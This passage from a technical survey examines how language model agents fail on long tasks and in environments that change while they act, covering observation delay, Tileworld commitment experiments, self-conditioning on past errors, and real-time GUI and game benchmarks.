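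The bandit differs more fundamentally from a language model agent in how it learns. It needs hundreds of noisy rewards to find out that an option has become worse. A language model agent that lists a directory again learns the new folder names in one step, and it already knows what to do with them. Having too little data may therefore cause such an agent few errors, but relying on old data still causes them.

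### Clocks, outside causes and late observations

Some processes that seem nonstationary become stationary when the modeller adds the time to the state. For example, if a shared drive becomes read-only every evening at six, saving a file works at 5:50 and fails at 6:10, so the action has a fixed effect only if the state includes the time. A model can represent any schedule of changes this way. But an agent passes through each moment of a run only once, so it can't learn from experience what works at 6:10 unless the schedule repeats. Adding the time therefore helps when every episode follows the same schedule, or when someone gives the agent the schedule in advance.

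A second approach splits the state into a part *x* that the agent can influence and an exogenous part *z* that it can't. The transition probabilities then factor:

*P*(*x*′, *z*′ | *x*, *z*, *a*) = *P*(*z*′ | *z*) × *P*(*x*′ | *x*, *z*, *a*)

The agent's action *a* appears only in the second factor, so the agent has no effect on *z*. An experimenter can therefore record one sequence of outside events and replay it to different agents, or to the same agent at a different speed, and any difference in the results must come from the agents. The outside part can still affect what the action does, as when a colleague deletes the folder the agent is about to use.

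The split is harder to make in practice. If a sync program renames files because the agent has just saved them, its behaviour is part of *x*, not drift. Experiments that move a target when a robot's gripper comes within reach also violate the condition, because a slower robot encounters the change later.

The factored form also does not represent duration, since a ten-minute action and a one-minute action each count as a single step.

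The third idea, observation delay, is closest to the folder case. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, describes an agent that sees the state from *τ* steps ago and chooses its action as if that were the present state. The agent can do better by also considering the actions it has chosen since then, whose results it hasn't seen yet. Combining the last observed state with these pending actions restores the Markov property, so standard algorithms apply again, but it also greatly increases the number of states. With ten possible actions, each observed state becomes 1,000 different situations at a delay of three steps and ten billion at a delay of ten.

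An agent that keeps track of its own actions knows what it has done to the world, but not what anyone else has done. If its actions had perfectly predictable effects and nothing else changed, it could work out the present state, and the delay would not reduce its reward. Otherwise, some loss of reward is unavoidable. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a longer delay lowers the highest reward any agent can achieve.

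A made-up example shows how fast this can happen. A record has two possible values and a 5% chance of switching between them at each step. Each of the agent's actions succeeds only if it matches the current value.

| Age of the observation, in steps | Chance that the agent is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 56% |

The rules never change, so the variation budget is zero, yet an agent with an observation twenty steps old does little better than chance. Its accuracy depends only on the age of the observation, not on the length of the task. A long task lowers accuracy if the agent looks only once, at the start. Over twenty steps, such an agent would be right 72% of the time. If it could look again every five steps without penalty, it would be right 91% of the time.

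The time an agent takes to choose an action also delays that action. Liotet notes that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, took more than thirty seconds over its first move. The delay did no harm because a Go board does not change while a player is choosing a move, and AlphaGo had time to spare. A trading agent that took as long would face different prices, and agents that operate live screens have the same problem.

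### Sticking to a plan or reconsidering it

Looking again usually takes time. In the example of the record, suppose that each look takes a whole step, so the next action relies on an observation that is already one step old. If the agent looked before every action, it would succeed on fewer than half of its steps, slightly worse than if it never looked and just guessed. It does best by looking after every seven actions, which makes 73% of its steps successful. If the record switched a quarter as often, the best interval would be thirteen actions. How often the agent should look depends on how fast the world changes relative to the agent, and only indirectly on how long the task is.

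Researchers on planning tested this trade-off long before language models existed. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) built a simulated grid on which a robot pushes tiles into holes for points while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. The experimenter can set how the robot reasons and how the world behaves, including how fast it changes. Pollack and Ringuette used the Tileworld to evaluate a strategy in which the agent normally keeps to its plan and considers only new opportunities that pass a filter. The main alternative at the time was to decide in advance what the agent should do in every situation, so that it wouldn't have to deliberate while acting. Pollack and Ringuette thought it was an open question whether that could work in complex domains.

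In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long planning took. In slowly changing worlds, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. In quickly changing worlds, the cautious agents could do better if planning was quick, since they gave up on targets that had disappeared and noticed new ones. Reconsidering at the right moment helped more than either strategy. For example, a bold agent that also dropped its plan when its target disappeared did better than one that carried on.

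These experiments vary the rate of change directly and keep the kind of task the same. But a faster world is also harder, because even a perfect agent can't reach a distant hole that closes after two steps. An agent's score therefore falls both because it loses opportunities and because its plans become outdated. Comparing a bold and a cautious agent at the same speed is more informative, since both face the same opportunities and differ only in how often they reconsider their plans. *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* (2004) notes that few features of the test worlds of that period are easy to isolate and measure. This is true to some extent even of Tileworld, perhaps the most adjustable of them. A rate of change in Tileworld can't be converted into a rate for an office network.

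The Tileworld results support the idea that drift harms agents partly because they fail to look again. But they also show why telling an agent to check constantly is poor advice, since ignoring changes gave the bold agents an advantage as long as little changed.

### Models that adapt through their context

A language model agent usually can't retrain itself during a task, so it adapts, if at all, through its context, the text of earlier observations, actions and notes that the scaffold gives the model. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys models that learn from reward in this way while their parameters stay fixed. It treats language model agents as a borderline case that qualifies only if the outcomes of earlier actions change what the agent does later.

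In a stable world, more context usually gives an agent more evidence about its task, but once the world changes, some of that context is out of date. Run and Ding define the worth of an item of context as the agent's expected reward when acting with the item minus its expected reward when acting without it. An outdated note has negative worth, however relevant it looks. A note's age alone doesn't determine its worth, because an old note becomes useful again if the earlier conditions return, and a recent one may already be wrong.

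What an agent keeps in its context plays the same role as the window of *W* choices. An agent that sees only its latest steps copes well with a permanent change but badly with a world that alternates between two conditions. The reverse is true of an agent that keeps everything. To test whether a longer context helps or hurts, Run and Ding propose giving agents the same sequence of changes with different contexts: the full history, only the recent part, or a history from which the experimenter has removed everything before the change. If the agent does much better with the cut history than with the full one, the old material was misleading it.

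They also separate three kinds of test that researchers often group together. If the world changes only between episodes and the agent receives a clear description of each new task, the test measures how well it follows descriptions. If the world changes during the agent's lifetime but the experimenter wipes its history at that point, the test measures how fast it learns from scratch. The agent has to decide which evidence to believe only when its context contains evidence from both before and after the change. Tests of language model agents under altered rules differ in the same way, and a good score on one kind is weak evidence of how an agent will do on the others.

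Summaries are particularly risky for language model agents because they turn many observations into general advice and often drop the date and circumstances. Run and Ding warn that after the environment changes, such advice can stay "fluent and authoritative while becoming wrong". They give no figure for how often this happens, and they add that many studies of language model agents lack the comparisons needed to tell, such as runs without memory or runs with outdated notes inserted deliberately. Existing proofs that a model can improve its policy from context generally assume that all the context comes from one stable kind of task. Run and Ding list a theory of limited, partly outdated context as an open problem.

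## Experiments on task length in worlds that stand still

Information in an agent's context cannot go out of date in a world that never changes, although it can still be wrong. The drift term of the failure model is therefore zero in experiments set in such worlds, and any loss of reliability comes from the task's length and difficulty.

### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes while carrying out the plan. Each model gets a fixed dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

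All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, but they did make errors when they had to do both and keep a running total.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as a run went on. A turn counts as right if the model adds correctly to whatever total it wrote before, so one slip doesn't count again on every later turn. The growing context or the model's own earlier mistakes might explain the drop. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an entirely correct history, so length alone reduces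 accuracy. It fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Larger models largely avoided the decline in accuracy when their earlier answers were correct, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But even these models got worse when their history contained wrong answers. "Thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, did help. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. A separate test measured the longest list of numbers each model could add in a single turn while getting at least 80% of the lists right. GPT-5 reached 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without any written reasoning, reached at most six.

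### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Later work confirms that earlier errors do harm, but makes it less certain that thinking generally prevents it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edits the earlier part of long answers and finds the same two effects, one from wrong content and one from length. According to *Contextual Drag* (2026), a failed attempt in the context can make new reasoning more likely to repeat its errors, even when the model identifies the attempt as wrong.

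Models seem to differ a lot in how much being good at a problem protects them from the effects of wrong earlier turns. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often a model solves each problem from a clean start and after wrong earlier turns. For GPT-4.1 the two rates were barely correlated (0.13), so being good at a problem gave it little protection. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73.

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker, because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning was present in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing repeated runs of one model on one task. Where the outcomes differed, the runs that strayed from the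 usual choice of tools were more likely to fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in the same data, one unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual. Comparing runs of the same task gives better evidence than comparing different tasks, though whatever caused the unusual tool choices could also have caused the failure.

An agent can also carry one wrong value forward without making any new mistake. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, number the records in a ledger as it processed them one at a time. Partway through, Serval secretly raised the model's last number by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count came before each record, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

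In data analysis, this kind of failure may be the most common one. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) attributes 52% of GPT-5.4's wrong turns to problems specific to long interactions. Across the models tested, the largest group within these problems was turns that were correct in themselves but used a wrong result from earlier. (Wang and colleagues call this "history error accumulation".)

Serval's reminder, which shows an agent the current state, can help the agent recover from its own bookkeeping errors even when the world hasn't changed. So if agents in a drift experiment do better after looking again, some of the gain may have nothing to do with drift. Measuring how much requires giving the same reminder in a world that doesn't change.

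### Length and difficulty apart

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) varies length and difficulty independently. Its test, Long-Transduction, gives a model a document made of many short records and asks it to transform each one and write out all the results in a single pass. Depending on the task, the model must add numbers, sort lists of random identifiers, replace codes with words from a dictionary, or transform tables. Each of these four tasks has four levels of difficulty (a sum can contain 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers), three formats and six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), counting input and output together. Each model gets five documents for each combination, 1,440 in total, and a program checks every record exactly.

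| Model | Records right at 4,000 tokens | Records right at 128,000 tokens | Documents with no error at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91% | 55% | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88% | 44% | 11 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71% | 14% | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 72% | 4% | 0 of 240 |

A smaller Qwen model got 41% of records right at the longest length, close to the larger Qwen model's score, and completed two documents. Nemotron 3 Nano and Kimi Linear completed none. Olmo 3.1's context is too short for the full test, and its score fell from 42% to 8% by 32,000 tokens.

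On average, the share of correct records fell by 62.8% from the shortest documents to the longest, and by 39.9% from the easiest records to the hardest. These figures don't show that length matters more, since length grew 32-fold and difficulty has no comparable scale. The experiments also didn't fully separate length from difficulty, because longer sums and lists take up more tokens, so a document of a given length contains fewer of them.

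Length hurt accuracy much more on some kinds of work than on others. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek still got 96% of the sums right but only 26% of the table entries, so writing some 60,000 tokens of output doesn't ruin accuracy by itself. The sorting results suggest that accuracy falls when models lose their place in the document. The models could still sort, since they wrote a properly sorted list more often than they wrote the right one. Removing the record numbers cut accuracy by about two thirds on sorting and on dictionary lookups. Some of that loss comes from the scoring, because without numbers a single skipped line makes every later line count as wrong.

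Serval's ledger shows how an error rate can rise because the later steps of a task are harder. The model also had to flag any code that it had seen before, and its errors at this rose from about 2 per 1,000 steps in the first half of the run to 11 in the second. But it did no worse on codes that had appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The extra errors came from codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, which can't occur early in a run, and from false alarms, which rose from 1 to 39 as the list of old codes grew. The model numbered all 8,000 records correctly, but when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each one, the numbering failed in every run.

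Both studies turned thinking off, and neither model could use tools or revise its work. An agent with a terminal could do most of Long-Transduction with a short script. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often current agents fail, but they show that performance can fall steeply even when the environment doesn't change.

### A geometric law that doesn't quite hold

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and concluded that success declines geometrically with task length, as it would under a constant hazard. In three of the four tasks, the model carries out a series of operations: updating account balances, following a variable through reassignments, or editing a string. In the fourth, an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes, calling a tool at each node to find the next. Geometric decline fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of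 36 combinations of model and task.

The task with tools looks more like a cliff:

| Model | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight hops but only 13% at sixteen. With a constant error rate per hop, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time at sixteen. The published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per cell, so small differences mean little. Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Early errors carried forward may explain some of that fall, but the fall doesn't fit a constant error rate either.

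The study's projections for real benchmarks also don't match its average per-step reliability. Mittal gives an average of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only 2%. The most likely explanation is that Mittal averaged the projections of many models and tasks with very different rates. If so, the 24% comes almost entirely from model-task combinations that hardly ever fail, and the curve describes the mixture better than it describes any one agent.

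Mittal's attempt to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length is more useful. Performance declined at about the same rate whether the model received all the operations in one message or one at a time. Shortening the context made the decline steeper, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps is the cause. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the shortened context also lacked the model's own earlier work. Sinha and colleagues found instead that a model did better when they showed it only its most recent turns. Their task was to keep a running total, which needs only the previous answer from the history, so cutting the history removed old mistakes and no useful information.

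### Does reliability fall faster than a constant hazard predicts?

Khanal and colleagues argue that agents fail more often on longer tasks. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs, and grouped the tasks by how long a human would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30, 30 to 120, and more than 120. With a basic scaffold, average success from the shortest group to the longest was 76%, 60%, 51%, and 52%.

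To test for a constant hazard, Khanal and colleagues treat a 30-to-120-minute task as four short ones in a row, so the predicted success rate is the fourth power of a model's success rate on short tasks. For Qwen3 30B the prediction is 33%, and the model achieved 22%. But when the same rule is applied to all ten models, eight did better than predicted. One of the eight is Mistral Nemo, their other example of an unusually fast fall. It did worse than predicted on 5-to-30-minute tasks but achieved 12% on the longer ones, against a prediction of 8%. Average success also didn't fall between the two longest groups of tasks. The averages mix easy and hard tasks, so the hazard could still rise within individual tasks, but the averages are no evidence that it does.

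The paper attributes the supposed fast decline to positively correlated errors, meaning that an agent that makes one mistake tends to make more. An appendix argues that this lowers the chance of getting through a task without any error. For a given error rate, correlation actually raises that chance, because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error. If errors are independent, 37% of runs contain none. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either every step fails or none does, 99% of runs contain none.

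Correlated errors can still reduce success by making recovery rarer. But if agents make their *first* error sooner than they would under a constant hazard, the simpler explanation is that the hazard is higher or rises on longer tasks. One of the paper's findings fits that explanation better. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the agent finished the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign of correlation, but an agent still on its first subtask has had little chance to build up errors, so the longest tasks were probably harder from the beginning.

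In the study, the drop in scores on longer tasks varied by kind of work. On a score that gives credit for completed subtasks, software work fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, against 15 to 25 for a software task that takes a person the same time. Both kinds of work use only local files, so their environments are static. Web research, which uses live search, fell from 0.80 to 0.63. The steepest decline was therefore in a static environment, though some of it may be an artefact, because the test software stopped any run that exceeded a limit on steps or tokens, and longer tasks reach such limits more often.

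### How agents finish long tasks anyway

METR measured a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, so long tasks don't always lead to collapse. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The models Mittal tested are much weaker. They range from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3, and the three proprietary ones are budget models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Small differences in accuracy per step have a large effect on long tasks. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 690.

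*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) shows that a fairly small model can reach similar accuracy. In its experiment, gpt-oss-120b computed MD5, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls that each depend on the last. The model has to carry four large numbers from call to call, and one wrong digit makes the result wrong. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer with one provider, 21 (62%) were exactly right, which is equivalent to an error on about one step in 400. Another 71 runs gave no answer, some of them because the experimenters aborted them. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate falls to 20%, or an error on about one step in 120. But nearly half of those runs stopped within the first 24 calls, so length was probably not the reason they stopped.

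Success depended on the scaffold returning the model's earlier reasoning to it on each turn. Without this, the same model on the same input usually failed early.

Agents can also repair mistakes more often in real tasks than when computing MD5 or a running total. In the model of clean and contaminated runs from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, with errors on 3% of steps, raising the chance of repair from zero to 25% per step increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents working on software often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents operating computers noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback and tended to stay stuck.

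An agent's chance of failing a long task also depends on how risky the steps are, not only on how many there are. METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, on every attempt and another third on none. Chance errors therefore decided the outcome only for the remaining third.

Success can therefore fall steeply as tasks get longer even in a static world, though a capable agent can also complete long tasks in one. Neither result shows how much failure drift could add in a changing world, because an agent that never rechecks its environment can do as well as a careful one until something changes. Self-conditioning could make drift more harmful, because each command that fails after an outside change adds another error to the agent's history.

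## Experiments in which the world moves while the agent thinks

A language model takes time to choose an action, and a live screen can change in the meantime. An experimenter can vary the agent's exposure to drift without adding steps to its task by either pausing the environment or letting it run while the model generates its answer.

The time between an agent's observation and its action varies widely. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, cite an average of 6.5 seconds on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop computer, and 4 to 15 seconds on Android phones. Their own test agent was slower, by their figures spending roughly 16 seconds per step generating text. Chen and Wang timed Agent S3, a scaffold that makes separate model calls to check the last action, plan the next one and find the right spot on the screen. Those calls took about 27 seconds per turn. Wen,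 Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, measured DeepSeek's models at about 0.047 seconds per token, so 8,000 tokens of reasoning take around six minutes.

In the theory of observation delay, a longer delay lowers the best reward an agent can achieve. In practice, how much the reward falls depends on what changes during the delay.

### A right decision that arrives wrong

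In one of Chen and Wang's tasks, Moving Balloon, the agent must click a balloon that drifts across the screen. While the model works out the balloon's position from one screenshot, the balloon keeps moving and newer screenshots arrive. The agent still clicks the old position, which the balloon left several seconds earlier.

When the balloon moved at 8 pixels per second, the agent succeeded in 100% of trials in Paused and in Replay, where a click on the balloon's original position still counts. It succeeded in 0% of trials in Live, where the click has to hit the balloon's current position, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline.

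The whole loss therefore came from correct answers that went out of date. The changing picture didn't confuse the agent, but the test of this was weak because the agent chose its click from the first screenshot and hardly used the later ones.

Chen and Wang then ruled out response time as the explanation. They kept the model call, the moment of commitment and the moment of receipt the same, and varied only which screenshot supplied the position. At speeds of 4 pixels per second or more, clicks based on the first screenshot always missed, and clicks based on the latest one always hit. The agent was equally slow in both cases, so the difference in results came from the age of its information.

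A newer screenshot doesn't always help. In another task, a notification stays on the screen for four seconds, but the agent needs 5.3 seconds to click it. The agent succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed in every Live one. A new screenshot just before the click would only have shown that the notification had gone. In a third task, a trading signal reverses after two seconds, so the agent has to sell after deciding to buy. Success again fell from 100% to 0%.

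The loss can also be partial. Chen and Wang report that an agent with separate planning and target-finding stages fell from 96% in Replay to 29% in Live, though they don't name the task.

These tasks are very short, and most need only one click or one typed code. Change alone made the agent fail every time, so drift can cause failure even in a short task. But the experiments can't show how often it does. Chen and Wang included only agents that had already passed the Paused version, and they chose speeds and moments that made the change fall within the model's thinking time. A slower balloon would have given the opposite result. Nearly all the success rates are close to 0% or 100%, because the movement is the same in each trial and the model takes a similar time to respond.

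### Keep, restart or update

Chen and Wang compared three ways an agent can respond when it discovers that its screenshot is outdated. It can carry out its original action, run the model again on a newer screenshot, or keep the decision and replace only the detail that changed, such as the position of the click. The table gives the number of successful trials out of 100 with the model Qwen3.8-27B.

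| What changes | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once and then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| A named balloon moves among others at 8 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 99 |

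When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, the agent's original click was slightly out of date but still hit it. Restarting took up to six seconds longer and made the agent miss every time, so it did more harm than the movement. Restarting worked when the change was over before the second attempt, as with the single jump and the new login code. Changes that stay in place for the rest of a task are therefore easier to recover from than continuous movement.

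Updating took about a thousandth of a second and almost always worked, but it relied on a small routine written for each task. The balloon routine only has to find the balloon again, because Chen and Wang decided in advance that nothing else would change. A general-purpose agent would first have to work out which part of its decision was out of date. When the trading signal reverses, changing a detail isn't enough, and the agent needs a new decision.

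The update's effect also depended on the model. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model trained to operate screens, the update raised success at 8 pixels per second from 0% to 69%.

The scaffold also determines much of the delay, so two agents built on the same model can face very different amounts of drift in the same world. Agent S3 spent about half of its response time writing out checks, analyses and plans. Chen and Wang's own controller skips most of this writing and cut the median response time by 85.5% with the same 27-billion-parameter model. The faster controller succeeded in every trial whether it had sixteen seconds to respond or eight, while S3 succeeded in 88% of trials with sixteen seconds and in none with eight.

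### Changes between two screenshots

Some events leave nothing on the screen for the agent to find later. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, a set of 149 desktop tasks in which important evidence can appear and vanish between two screenshots. In one example, a login page briefly displays a message about a cache error and an instruction to click "Refresh". An agent that misses the message sees an ordinary login page and repeatedly clicks "Login".

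The best ordinary agent, based on the model Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks. The same model scored 25.8% on OSWorld, but OSWorld's tasks are different, so the gap doesn't measure how much missed events lower the score. Liu and colleagues would have needed a second version of each task, in which the message stays on the screen, to measure that.

To show the agent events it had missed, a program selected informative frames from a recording of the screen and added them to the agent's input. This raised success from 15.1% to 17.4%, or by three or four tasks. The full system, which also used GPT-5.4-mini to review the agent's progress, reached 22.1%. When Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed its own work instead, the system completed only 11.3% of the tasks, fewer than the plain agent. Much of the improvement seems to come from a better reviewer, and only a small part from seeing the missed events.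 Even the best version failed more than three quarters of the tasks, so missed evidence was probably not the main obstacle for these fairly weak agents.

### Deadlines on a simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer and more realistic tasks in a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, messages, a calendar, shopping and taxis. Events occur on their own schedule, so a friend may reply or an email may arrive while the agent is still working out its next action.

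*ARE* (2025), a report from Meta on the underlying platform, explains that simulated time passes while the model generates text, so a slow answer uses up time in the phone's world. The clock stops between turns, when the agent has reported back and is waiting for the user. If the agent chooses to wait for something, the simulation skips ahead to the next event, so a scenario that covers several hours can finish in minutes. The agent learns of some events through notifications, which the scaffold inserts just before the next model call, so it can't react to an event while the model is generating text. To keep server faults from counting against a model, Froger and colleagues pause the simulation during each call and then move its clock forward by the time the answer should have taken.

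Gaia2 has 800 basic scenarios in five groups, one of which, Time, directly tests whether the agent acts at the right time. In one scenario, the agent asks the user's colleagues who will order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A program checks every action that changes something on the phone, including whether it happened within the permitted time.

| Model | Time tasks solved, clock running | Time tasks solved, no thinking delay |
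|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8.1% | 26.7% |

Removing the delay turned about a third of GPT-5's failed runs and a fifth of Claude's into successes, a large effect in a matched experiment on realistic tasks. But about two thirds of GPT-5's runs and almost three quarters of Claude's still failed when thinking took no time. Froger and colleagues attribute the small gains of weaker models to the difficulty of the tasks. They also note that some scenarios require several actions within a narrow window, which their scaffold can't manage because it makes only one tool call at a time. Without the delay, messages still arrive on the phone on schedule, and the agent still has to notice that three minutes have passed.

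More thinking made GPT-5 better at ordinary tasks and worse at timed ones. At its minimal, low and high reasoning settings, it solved 32%, 53% and 69% of the Execution tasks, which require a long series of actions in the right order, but only 5.2%, 2.3% and 0.0% of the Time tasks. This is the same trade-off between care and speed as in the failure model.

Lateness appears to cause most of the damage here. An agent that orders the cab too late may know exactly who has replied. Answering faster would help it, but rereading the messages wouldn't. Adaptability and Noise, the two groups of scenarios that involve unexpected changes more directly, don't have a version with the clock stopped. Noise also mixes irrelevant events with random tool failures, so its scores can't isolate drift.

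All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may be both faster and more accurate, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The size of the effect may change, but its direction should hold for longer, because any model that spends simulated time thinking has less time left to act.

### Difficulty and time pressure separately

Real-Time Reasoning Gym, built by Wen and colleagues, lets researchers adjust the difficulty of a task and the speed of its environment separately. It consists of three games. In Freeway the agent crosses a road with moving traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. Wen and colleagues can make a game harder by requiring a longer crossing, adding obstacles or lengthening a kitchen counter. They also set how many tokens the agent may generate before the game advances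 by one step. If the agent has no move ready, the game applies a default move, such as continuing straight ahead in Snake.

The experiments compared three designs. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1 to reason for as long as it needs, then carries out a series of moves. The fast agent uses DeepSeek-V3 without extended reasoning and chooses one move at a time. The combined agent, AgileThinker, runs both models at once, and V3 reads the latest state of the game along with R1's unfinished reasoning. The table gives average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, scaled so that 1 is the best score any agent achieved.

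| Tokens per game step | Approximate real time | Planning agent | Fast agent | Combined agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 25 minutes | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 13 minutes | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 6 minutes | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 3 minutes | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The planning agent's score fell from near perfect to almost zero, although the games were no harder. In one game of Snake, the snake kept moving while the agent reasoned about an old position, and the finished plan steered the snake into a wall. Wen and colleagues kept the fast agent's answers short enough for every setting, so its score is constant by design.

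Scores also fell as the games got harder. With the game advancing every 8,000 tokens, the fast agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, even though it always answered in time. The planning agent's score fell from 0.31 to 0.04. Harder games presumably require more thinking, which leaves the planning agent's plans further out of date, but the published scores can't show how much of its decline comes from this. For these models, they cover different difficulties at only one speed, and other speeds at only one difficulty.

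The game moved only once every six minutes, but the planning agent reasoned at such length that it still failed. A model that needed fewer tokens or produced them faster would face less change while it reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern in Freeway, where its score fell from 0.93 to 0.05 as time pressure rose. Both results come from games, where standing still can be fatal, whereas an agent working on a spreadsheet can usually think for six minutes without harm.

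In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents under such pressure lost because of wrong moves, which the researchers call logic errors, and how often they lost because the game changed while the agent was still thinking. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to play Frogger, another game about crossing a busy road, and tested three versions of the model on a task they hadn't used in training.

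| Training method | Tokens per game update | Lost through a wrong move | Lost while thinking | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the agent | 400 | 0% | 51% | 49% |
| The game waits for the agent | 50 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The agent must answer before every update | 400 | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| The agent must answer before every update | 50 | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| The game speeds up during training | 400 | 2% | 3% | 95% |
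| The game speeds up during training | 50 | 12% | 19% | 69% |

At 50 tokens per update, the agent trained in a game that waited for its moves lost every time because it was too slow. The agent that had to answer at once was never too slow, but it lost three quarters of its games through bad moves. Both agents were short of time, but someone classifying these losses would attribute the first agent's to drift and the second agent's to poor reasoning. The classification depends partly on how the designer told the agent to use its time.

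The third agent learned when to stop thinking and received new game states while it reasoned. In a separate test on Snake, the new states helped more when the agent had more time to use them. They raised its average reward from 0.56 to 0.94 when the game advanced every 200 tokens, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 when it advanced every 50.

### How often an outdated screen decides the outcome

Experiments with balloons and speeding cars show that drift can determine whether an agent succeeds. Su and colleagues studied ordinary desktop work to find out how often it does. Their system, NightWatch, adds a small model that monitors the screen while an unmodified agent does its task. It can interrupt the agent's reasoning when a new dialog, an error or a different page appears, cancel an action whose target has changed, and wake the agent as soon as the screen has settled instead of after a fixed wait.

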